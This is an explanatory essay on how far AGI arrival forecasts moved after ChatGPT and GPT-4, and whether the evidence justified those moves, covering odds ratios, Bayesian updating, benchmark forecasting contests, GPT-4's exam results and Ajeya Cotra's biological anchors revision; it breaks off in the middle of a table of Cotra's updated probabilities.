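# How far AGI forecasts moved after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and whether the evidence justified it

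## What an AGI forecast states and how to measure a revision

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Researchers, professional forecasters and users of online prediction platforms have for years published estimates of when it will arrive. Between 2022 and 2024 most of those estimates moved earlier, some by more than a decade within about a year. In that period OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT (30 November 2022) and the more capable model GPT-4 (March 2023). The estimates have since moved further. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that expert forecasts had shifted over five years from mid-century towards the near term, in a review for the research organisation RAND titled *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

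Whether the evidence justified a revision made between 2022 and 2024 depends on what event the forecaster had in mind, how they had spread probability over the years, and what they already expected to see. A reader can't judge this from the change in date alone.

### A distribution, not a year

A careful forecaster spreads probability over all possible arrival dates, including "never", rather than picking one year. Adding up the probability year by year gives a rising curve that shows the chance AGI will have arrived by each date. The median date is the year when that curve reaches 50%. The tails are the probability on very early and very late dates. The late tail is usually much longer, since AGI can't arrive before today but could take centuries.

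In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord discusses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for expecting AGI soon. Kokotajlo published a probability distribution for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The single most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the middle 80% of the probability ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord objects that almost anyone told "four years", the distance to the median, would take it to mean "three to five years". AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points on the distribution instead, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103.

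Confusing a forecast's most likely year with its median can also make an unchanged forecast look revised, or exaggerate a real revision. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project objected that several newspapers had compared its old most likely year with a newer median, which overstated how much later its forecast had become.

Surveys add a further step, because few respondents will draw a whole curve. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked each researcher for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a curve (a gamma distribution) to them, and averaged the curves. The median depended heavily on the form of the question. It was 17 years away when respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, but 34 years away when they were given years and asked for probabilities.

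### Three targets that are easy to confuse

Transformative AI is AI with an effect on the world at least as large as the industrial revolution's. The researcher Ajeya Cotra chose it as the target of the 2020 "biological anchors" forecast. Grace and colleagues' surveys use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This condition is stricter in one respect, because machines that complement human workers might transform the world without outperforming them at every task. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) also uses HLMI for *human-level* machine intelligence, which covers almost all economically relevant tasks rather than every task.

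The same forecasters can look like believers in mid-century AI or like near-total sceptics, depending on the target they are asked about. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports on a 2022 tournament that included superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy on shorter-run questions. In the tournament, those who also answered a follow-up survey gave a median date of 2060 for "advanced AI", a system that could, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it. In the follow-up, they gave a 13% chance by 2070 to AGI, which the survey described as cheap AI able to fully replace human labour, or a comparably profound transformation. They gave a 3.8% chance by the same year to transformative AI, which the survey defined as world output growing more than 15% in a year. Hadshar thinks some of the difference between these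 answers is plain inconsistency.

Grace and colleagues found a similar gap. Their respondents' median forecast was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. In both cases, the researchers told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. They call the gap surprising and say they can't account for it. Sarma and colleagues separate technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society as forecasting targets, and attribute part of the disagreement among forecasters to such differences. They add that people with the same definitions and data still reach very different conclusions.

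A revision has to be the difference between two forecasts of the same event by the same person, group or platform, so the gap between Cotra's 2020 median and a survey's 2023 median doesn't count.

### Four ways to measure the move

At the start of 2022, a hypothetical forecaster puts the median date for AGI at the start of 2052 and assumes that the chance of arrival is the same in every year until it happens. Statisticians call such a waiting time memoryless. If the median wait is *m* years, the chance that AGI has still not arrived after *n* years is 2^(−*n*/*m*). The chance that it has not arrived by the start of 2042, after twenty years, is therefore 2^(−20/30), or 63%, which leaves a 37% chance that it has. At the start of 2024, after watching two years of progress, the forecaster moves the median to the start of 2042.

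| Measure | Start of 2022 | Start of 2024 | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median date | 2052 | 2042 | 10 years earlier |
| Years remaining to the median | 30 | 18 | 12 fewer, a fall of 40% |
| Probability by the start of 2042 | 37% | 50% | up 13 percentage points |
| Odds by the start of 2042 | 0.59 | 1.00 | odds ratio of 1.7 |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the odds ratio is the odds after the revision divided by the odds before. The odds ratio is a better measure of changes in small probabilities than percentage points are. Going from 48% to 52% adds four points and multiplies the odds by about 1.2. Going from 1% to 5% is a substantial change of belief that also adds four points, but it multiplies the odds by more than five.

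An odds ratio applies to a specific deadline, so one revision can produce several. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt lowered the probability of fully automated AI research and development from 25% to 15% by the start of 2029, and from 50% to 45% by the start of 2033. The odds ratios are about 0.53 and 0.82, so the evidence counted mainly against very early arrival. Multiplying the odds ratios of successive revisions for the same deadline gives the net change. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised the probability for the end of 2028, the same deadline as the start of 2029, from around 15% to just under 30%, an odds ratio of about 2.4. The combined odds ratio is about 1.3 (0.53 × 2.4), a small net increase even though each revision was fairly large.

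A ten-year shift sounds like a bigger change than an odds ratio of 1.7 because the invented forecaster's probability curve is flat just before the median. An odds ratio of *k* moves the median to the date at which the old probability was 1/(1+*k*), so a ratio of 1.7 moves it to the date that used to stand at 37%. The forecaster's original probability rises by only 13 points between 2042 and 2052, which puts that date ten years before the old median. If a colleague had the same 2052 median but a probability that rose by five points a year around it, the same odds ratio would move the median by less than three years.

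Real forecasts have this shape. Between Grace and colleagues' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved thirteen years earlier, while the date with a 10% chance moved only two, from 2029 to 2027. The 50% date for full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier, but that curve is spread over even more years, so the larger shift doesn't mean respondents changed their minds nearly four times as much.

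*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) proves that someone who reports only an expected value, such as next quarter's inflation, can change it often and by large amounts without an outsider being able to prove them irrational. The size of a reasonable change depends on how widely the possible values are spread, which the expected value doesn't show. A median date has much the same problem. A probability for a fixed deadline avoids it because the probability must lie between 0 and 1. A median can also hide a revision. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their dates but said that better models and evidence had made them somewhat more confident.

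### What two quiet years do

The passage of time without AGI is itself evidence. If a forecaster thought AGI might arrive in 2022 or 2023 and it didn't, the probabilities of the remaining outcomes must rise to make up the total. If the wait is memoryless, meaning the chance of arrival in the next year stays the same until AGI arrives, the median is always the same number of years away. The invented forecaster, who learned only that AGI hadn't arrived in two years, should therefore move the median from 2052 to 2054, keeping it 30 years away.

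Meanwhile, the probability of AGI by a fixed deadline falls as time passes without it. The forum post *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction curves* (2022) shows that, if the yearly chance is constant, the new probability of non-arrival is the old one raised to the power of the time left divided by the original time. With 18 of the 20 years left, 0.63 becomes 0.63^(18/20), or 0.66, so the chance of AGI by 2042 falls from 37% to 34%.

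This changes how to read the table. Against 34%, a probability of 50% gives an odds ratio of 1.9 rather than 1.7, and against a median of 2054, the move is twelve years rather than ten. A forecaster who repeats "2052" in 2024 has also shortened their timeline slightly, because the wait has gone from 30 years to 28 (an odds ratio of about 1.1 for the 2042 deadline).

The size of the correction depends on how the forecast spreads probability across years. A forecaster who thought AGI nearly impossible before 2030 learns almost nothing when it doesn't arrive in 2022 or 2023, so an unchanged date is close to no change. Most forecasts based on growing computing power start with a low yearly chance that rises for a while, so a correction of two full years is too large for them.

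### Bayes' rule and the expectation rule

Bayes' rule gives the right size for a change of belief. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. After adjusting for the passage of time, the odds ratio of a revision should equal the likelihood ratio of what the forecaster learned. This is the main reason to prefer the odds ratio to the other measures.

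Suppose the invented forecaster had given an AI system with certain abilities a 62% chance of appearing by 2024 if AGI was coming by 2042, and a 32% chance if it wasn't. If the system appears by 2024, the likelihood ratio is 62/32, or about 1.9, and the forecaster's probability of AGI by 2042 rises from 34% to 50%.

If the system had not appeared, the same arithmetic would have lowered the forecast to about 22%. The forecaster gave the system a 42% chance of appearing, and 42% of 50 plus 58% of 22 is about 34, the original forecast. The two must match because today's probability must always equal the expected value of tomorrow's. Yudkowsky (2007) derives this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* and concludes that nobody can legitimately plan to become more confident on average. A forecaster who would not have lowered their forecast after a disappointing GPT-4 therefore could not justify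 raising it a lot after an impressive one.

The rule concerns the average expected change, so a forecaster can think a small move in one direction is very likely, as long as an unlikely large move in the other direction balances it. For example, the forecaster could expect the fall from 37% to 34% over two quiet years, but there was also a chance of about 4.5% that AGI would arrive in those two years and raise the probability to 100%.

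### What "proportionate" means

A revision is proportionate if it is the change that the forecaster's own earlier beliefs and degree of surprise justify. Take a second forecaster who also stands at 34% for 2042 but who has been reading the research papers closely, and who had thought the new system 95% likely to appear by 2024 if AGI was coming by 2042 and 90% likely otherwise. The likelihood ratio is barely above 1, and the right response to the release is to go from 34% to 35%. One product can rightly move one person a great deal and another hardly at all. (Had the system *failed* to appear, the second forecaster should have dropped to about 20%.)

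A surprising event is evidence about when AGI will arrive only if it was more likely with AGI near than with AGI far off, or the reverse. Someone might be astonished that a hundred million people wanted to talk to a chatbot, but if that popularity was equally unlikely in both cases, they should not change their forecast because of it.

The standard is hard to apply because few forecasters write down in advance how likely they think the evidence is. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) are a good exception in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They estimated from an outside evaluator's report that AI was speeding up progress at one leading company by a factor of 1.7. They also disclosed that, less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their own model. They reported their revision alongside this,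 so readers can at least compare its size with how unexpected the evidence was. Kokotajlo, whose forecast had been the earliest among them, had given even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would come before 2029. Now all of them thought it likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

A revision can be proportionate to the evidence and still leave the forecast wrong. This happens when a forecaster starts with a badly mistaken probability curve and changes it only as much as the evidence warrants. Someone who overreacts to a product demonstration may also land on the right year by chance.

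### Three readings of 2022 to 2024

If the revisions were proportionate to the evidence, forecasters should have moved when they learned something they hadn't expected, at different times and by different amounts depending on what they already knew. Their later revisions should not have been predictable from their earlier ones. *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) turns this into a test. If a forecast already uses all the available information, its next revision is uncorrelated with the last.

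Others suspect that people overreacted to vivid products, moving their probabilities further than the evidence warranted. In that case, revisions should cluster around product launches and press attention, even where the underlying results were already public, and the forecast dates should move later again as the impression fades. That drift alone can't show whether people overreacted, because some kinds of overreaction barely affect the correlation between successive revisions, as Augenblick and Rabin show. They propose a test that instead compares the total movement of a belief with the uncertainty it removes.

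If instead the revisions were too small given the growth of compute, forecasters should have lagged behind published measurements of that growth, revised in several modest steps, and kept moving their dates earlier in later years even without new surprises. Nordhaus found a similar pattern in forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In fifty of fifty-one tests, successive revisions went in the same direction more often than they should have, which usually means that forecasters are taking in news too slowly.

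*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. The same forecaster could easily have overreacted to a chatbot launch and underreacted to a decade of compute growth.

The direction of later revisions is also weaker evidence than it looks. Even rational forecasters will all move their forecasts earlier again if the next few years happen to bring more surprises of the same kind. Forecasters who read the same papers and each other's posts will move together, so five such revisions in 2025 or 2026 may amount to little more than one observation.

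## What ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed that was not already known

If ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly had abilities that earlier research had shown, someone who followed the field closely had little reason to change their forecast on the day of either launch. In that case, anyone who did change it then was learning about earlier results, reacting to something other than capability, or overreacting.

A launch can bring four kinds of news. It can reveal a capability that no earlier system had, or show that a known trend has continued, for example that a much larger model still improves at the expected rate. It can also prove that people will use the product and pay for it, and it can set off investment in larger successors. New capabilities and continued trends are evidence about how hard AGI is to build. Demand is not direct evidence of this, since a hugely popular chatbot could still be a technical dead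 end, but it attracts money for the computing power that the next models need.

### What was public by the end of 2021

Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of a text. They measure its errors with a number called the loss, which is lower when the predictions are better. In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, showed that the loss falls smoothly as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of training text and the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). For compute *C*, with a constant *C*₀, the relation is:

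L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11%, and this held across eight orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend flattening, though they noted that it eventually must. They expected larger models to outperform those that existed then.

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes eight versions, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), each trained on 300 billion word fragments. Training the largest took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) shows that the models' average accuracy on 42 benchmarks rose with size, and rose fastest when the prompt included a few worked examples. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that several participants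 at a workshop on GPT-3 expected the trend to continue for much larger models.

A close follower could already infer that the next large model would be better on average, but not which particular skills it would have. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) collected examples of skills that improved suddenly as models grew. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion version got 8% and the 175-billion version 80%. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic and professional subjects on which guessing scores 25%. Its versions below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%. The paper compares this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal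 average.

### The first half of 2022

In January 2022, OpenAI gave developers access to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions. It showed that extra training could make an existing model much more useful without making it larger.

In March 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU with a quarter of Gopher's parameters. Developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on, and a smaller model trained on more text could perform better for the same compute. Google's PaLM followed in April, with 540 billion parameters. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, raised its score on a set of grade-school mathematics problems by about 40 points.

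Then, on 30 June, Google announced Minerva, a version of PaLM further trained on mathematical and technical writing. It solved 50.3% of the problems in MATH, a set of hard high-school competition questions on which the best model had scored 6.9% in March 2021. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", which introduced the benchmark, had argued that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as scale, because accuracy was rising so slowly with model size.

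### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley whose group had helped create MATH, commissioned forecasts of the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. This makes it possible to compare what informed people expected with what happened, without relying on their memories. Between 60 and 70 forecasters took part through the platform Hypermind. They gave full probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check whether each result fell inside their 90% interval as well as how far it was from their central estimate. The first results were:

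| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Both language results fell outside the 90% intervals, on the high side. On adversarial images, progress was slower than forecast.

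The prizes were small, about $80 per person for each benchmark over the four years, and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. But better-paid forecasters without that limit also underestimated progress. Steinhardt had paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, and Minerva's result in 2022 was already at around the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast. Eli Lifland, who had entered the Hypermind contest himself, thought it 90% likely that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile if the interface had let him enter any distribution.

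The MATH result still needs some discounting, because Google announced Minerva on the day the question closed. A day earlier the record was about 7%, and the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic. Much of the gain also came from technique. Having the model answer each problem many times and taking the most common answer added almost 17 points, whereas the 540-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 62-billion version by only 7. The jump is therefore stronger evidence for the claim that researchers could quickly get more out of large models than for the claim that size alone would be enough. MMLU is a better measure of how surprised forecasters were, because the record had moved in steps and the deciding result was three months old when the question closed. Their MMLU forecasts were about ten points too low.

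After this miss, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023 in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022). His reasoning shows how much an outsider could infer in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT. Chinchilla held the MMLU record at 67.5%. Minerva scored 20 points higher than Chinchilla on the science and mathematics questions, which made up a third of the test, so a model with the strengths of both would score about 74%. Scores had been rising by roughly 1.2 points a month. At three-quarters of that pace, another year would add about 11 points, bringing the score to 85%. Steinhardt chose a median of 82% to allow for an 18% chance that nobody would publish a better general model in that time.

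GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, at the 66th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast. On MATH, a version of GPT-4 with extra mathematical training scored 69.6%, slightly below his median of 73%. The crowd forecast on Metaculus, an online prediction platform, was slightly more accurate overall than Steinhardt's. The MATH result fell within the range Hypermind's forecasters predicted, but they were badly wrong about MMLU again. Their median MMLU forecast in July was 72.5%, lower than Steinhardt thought a combination of two existing models could reach, and GPT-4's score was far outside their final distribution.

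GPT-4's MMLU score was a mild surprise to someone who had studied the results of early 2022. Steinhardt had given about a one-in-three chance to a score at least that high. By Bayes' rule, a result with that probability could at most triple his probability of AGI by 2042, and only if AGI by then required such a score. It didn't require 86% on MMLU in 2023, so this result alone should have raised his AGI forecast by much less.

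Other forecasters had more to learn. In the first round of the 2022 tournament that Hadshar analysed, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH record was only 55%, because they had not foreseen Minerva. They later raised that estimate, but by August 2023 Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance that the 2024 MMLU record would exceed the superforecasters' final 95th percentile for that benchmark, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the AI experts'.

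Two language benchmarks are a narrow base for a claim about AI progress in general. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. Metaculus's forecasts on those 69 showed no overall bias. Progress on benchmarks was faster than predicted, but the measures of compute and the number of publications grew more slowly than predicted. One of the compute measures covered supercomputers that do little AI training. Forecasts of benchmark results have since become more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and an actual result of 40.7%. On the Cybench benchmark, though, the median forecast was still 20 points too low.

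### ChatGPT, 30 November 2022

OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT as a free "research preview" and said it was built on a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year. OpenAI used the same method as for InstructGPT, with small changes to the data. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both user and assistant, and then ranked alternative answers from the model. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings and used it to train the chatbot to give answers that people would prefer.

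OpenAI had not previously announced the GPT-3.5 series, as AIwire (2022) noted at the time. But developers could already use these models in their own software, according to *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who made it* (MIT Technology Review, 2023). OpenAI had not offered them to the general public. Liam Fedus, one of ChatGPT's developers, told the magazine that the team hadn't wanted to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance".

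Developers who had used the earlier models therefore learned little from ChatGPT about what language models could do. They also learned nothing new about how quickly the models were improving, since the announcement described no larger model and reported no benchmark scores. But a member of the public who had last paid attention to chatbots in 2019 saw several years of progress at once. That person could reasonably have changed their forecast a lot, though most of the evidence behind the change dated from 2020 to early 2022.

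However, even a well-read forecaster could have learned something from what people discovered by using ChatGPT, although it's hard to say how much. Ganguli and colleagues had pointed out that nobody knows everything a language model can do until someone tries the right input. For example, when a company built a fantasy role-playing game on GPT-3, players found ways to make it discuss any topic. ChatGPT was free and put an existing model in front of far more people, who found uses and failures that its developers had not.

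The main new thing ChatGPT showed was how many people wanted to use it. A press account quoted by Willison (2023) describes a betting pool among OpenAI employees on the number of users in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million in five days. By January it had passed 100 million monthly users, and in February OpenAI introduced a paid version, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Inside OpenAI*. Futurism reported that OpenAI's alignment lead said they still didn't understand its popularity. If OpenAI's own staff didn't foresee this demand, outside forecasters are unlikely to have expected it.

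The investment was only partly new. Microsoft had been funding OpenAI since 2019, and Fortune's *The inside story of ChatGPT* credits "billions from Microsoft" with making the product possible, so some of the money came before the demand for ChatGPT. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a further multibillion-dollar investment. In the week of GPT-4's release, Microsoft and Google announced plans to build generative AI into their office software.

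How far this should have moved an AGI forecast depends on what the forecaster had assumed about spending. Someone who already expected companies to spend billions of dollars on a single training run within a decade learned only that spending was on course, but someone who had expected investors to lose patience after GPT-3 had good reason to bring their date forward, even if the chatbot itself didn't impress them.

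### GPT-4, 14 March 2023

GPT-4 was a new and more capable model, so it could bring news of all four kinds. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) devotes a section to how much of its performance the company had predicted. Shortly after the training run began, and without using any partial results from it, OpenAI fitted a curve to the losses of much smaller models:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Because *b* is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant *c* is the loss that would remain however much compute was used, because part of any text is unpredictable. The smaller models each used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of the training data.

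A loss doesn't tell anyone what a model can do, so OpenAI also predicted results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The measure was the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that work. Averaged over a group of problems, the logarithm of the pass rate followed this approximate law, where α and *k* are positive constants:

−average[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

As compute grows, the right-hand side approaches zero and the pass rate approaches 100%. OpenAI recorded its predictions before training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. In the example it published, the third-easiest group, the prediction was very close to GPT-4's actual result. Predictions for most of the other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than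 predicted on the easiest group.

Extrapolating pass rates from smaller models worked only for problems that every one of those models could solve at least once, given enough attempts. If small models never succeed at a task, there is no pass rate to extrapolate. On Hindsight Neglect, a test of judging whether a gamble was wise regardless of whether it paid off, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the pattern. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) argues that multiple-choice tests such as MMLU are also hard to predict because scores depend on the probability a model gives to the wrong options. A model can become more confident in the right answer and still choose a wrong one, so a forecast has to get both probabilities right.

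OpenAI's staff can't have been much surprised by the final loss, but the confirmed prediction was still some evidence, because the curve might have bent. A forecaster might have given a 20% chance that it would bend, and put the probability of AGI by 2042 at 40% if it held and 10% if it bent. Their overall probability would then have been 34%, and learning that the curve had held would raise it to 40%. That rise is much smaller than the changes in most published forecasts during this period.

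Outsiders knew the general scaling law, but OpenAI disclosed neither GPT-4's size nor its training compute, so they had to trust OpenAI's graph and couldn't check whether the model had improved as much as its compute implied. They also learned of the model late. One participant in Steinhardt's contest skipped the MMLU question because they had already known GPT-4's result for months.

### The exam results

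What most people noticed was a list of examinations written for humans. OpenAI gave GPT-4 no specific training for them. A minority of the questions had appeared in its training data, so OpenAI also scored each exam without those questions and reported the lower of the two results. A selection shows how uneven the gains were:

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 213 of 400 (about 10th percentile) | 298 of 400 (about 90th) |
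| LSAT (law school admission) | 149 (about 40th) | 163 (about 88th) |
| GRE Verbal (graduate admission) | 154 of 170 (about 63rd) | 169 of 170 (about 99th) |
| GRE Writing | 4 of 6 (about 54th) | 4 of 6 (about 54th) |
| AP Calculus BC (advanced school course) | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 36 of 150 | 30 of 150 |
| LeetCode, hard programming problems | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |

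These scores are now history: in 2026 esoteric mathematical theorems were falling to AI by the dozen, as Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* recounts.

The public would naturally compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. For researchers, the strongest published systems of any kind are a better comparison, and GPT-4's lead over those was often smaller. On HumanEval, GPT-4 scored 67.0%, while GPT-3.5 scored 48.1% alone and 65.8% with a method for selecting its best answers. On grade-school mathematics, GPT-4 scored 92.0%, against a previous best of 87.3%, but its training data included part of that benchmark's training set. The gain was larger on MMLU, where the record had been 75.2%. On a reading test called DROP, GPT-4 was several points behind a specialised system. No earlier model had matched or beaten so many specialised systems at once without separate training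 for each test. Even experts learned something new about AI capabilities from this, though much of the advance came from combining strengths that different systems already had.

The bar exam result was the most widely repeated and held up worst. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, could find no documentation for the 90th-percentile figure in OpenAI's report. Conversion charts from the February Illinois bar exam give a figure close to it, but most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than the usual candidates. The same score is at about the 68th percentile among July candidates.

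Martínez then estimated the score distribution for first-time test-takers from official average scores and New York's pass rate, assuming a bell curve. GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays. Among those who passed, it was at the 48th percentile overall according to the paper's abstract, or the 45th according to its tables, and at about the 15th on the essays. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score almost exactly but questioned the essay score because the grading hadn't followed the official procedure. The researchers who ran the original test rejected the lower percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so*.

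The correction lowers GPT-4's percentile more than it reduces the improvement over GPT-3.5, because GPT-3.5 also falls on the new scale, to about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates. The improvement is now about 60 percentile points instead of 80. Forecasters who had raised their probability of early AGI because GPT-4 reportedly outperformed nine in ten aspiring lawyers should have reversed part of that increase, and more of it than those who were impressed mainly by the improvement between the two models.

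## The biological anchors forecast: from 2050 to 2040

The best-documented revision of the period came before ChatGPT. On 3 August 2022, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, as Stein-Perlman (2022) noted in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. Because her earlier date came from a published model and she listed her reasons for changing it, readers can examine this revision piece by piece, which they can't do with a crowd's median.

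### From brains to dates

In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, Cotra set the threshold for transformative AI at tenfold faster growth, with the world economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. To forecast when such AI will arrive, her model estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and when a developer could afford that much.

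*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) starts from the human brain, because the brain proves that some amount of computation is enough for general intelligence. Cotra's central estimate is that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. She assumed a transformative model would need ten times as many, to allow for the shortcomings of 2020 designs. To get the model's size, she divided this by the number of operations per parameter, which is fairly constant across neural networks and which she put at roughly 30 per second for a model running at human speed. The result is about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

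The compute needed to train such a model is:

training compute = F × H × KP^α

*F* is the number of operations per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. *P* is the number of parameters, and *KP*^α is the number of data points that a model of that size needs, with *K* and α estimated from experiments on existing networks. *H* is the effective horizon length, or how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback in about a second, while one that runs a company might wait months. Compute is proportional to *H*, so a horizon of one year requires about 30 million times as much compute as one second. Cotra called *H* her biggest source of uncertainty.

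She divided the possible horizons into three bands and added three other ways of using biology to guess the requirement. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives the medians and weights:

| Anchor | Median training compute (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: what a brain does between birth and age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome: as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
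| Brain-sized network, horizon of 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of 1 million to 1 billion seconds | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution: what all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None: every anchor is much too low | – | 10% |

Even the short-horizon network needs about 300 million times the compute of GPT-3. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight, partly because it implied a substantial chance that training runs as large as the one for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, would already have been transformative.

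The weighted mixture gives a probability distribution over the compute required. To turn it into dates, Cotra estimated the largest affordable training run for each year from 2025 to 2100. She assumed that the price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years, levelling off once it had fallen a millionfold. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, a rate that later proved much too slow, and that spending on the largest training run would grow quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is then the probability that a developer could afford the required compute by that year.

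Until they reach their limits, these three trends together multiply affordable compute by about 2.5 each year, or tenfold every two and a half years. Cutting the compute requirement tenfold therefore brings the date forward by about two and a half years.

The result was an 8% chance before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model overstated the chance of very early arrival because it left out unforeseen obstacles such as regulation, and understated the chance of arrival by later dates because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

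Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews how critics' objections to the model have held up. Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors altogether. He also argued that if the existing approach would take until the 2050s, researchers would find a better one sooner. Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluator Apollo Research objected that Cotra had entered the growth rates as single numbers instead of ranges, which made the forecast overconfident. Almost all the spread in her dates came from uncertainty about the compute requirement, so the model made little allowance for error in her estimates of how fast compute and algorithms would improve.

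### Three times the odds by 2036, one and a half times by 2050

*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) revised the probability of transformative AI to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Cotra included 2036 because her colleague Holden Karnofsky had claimed in 2016 that there was more than a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

| Transformative AI by | 2020 | 2022 | Odds ratio |
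|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 15% | 2.0 |
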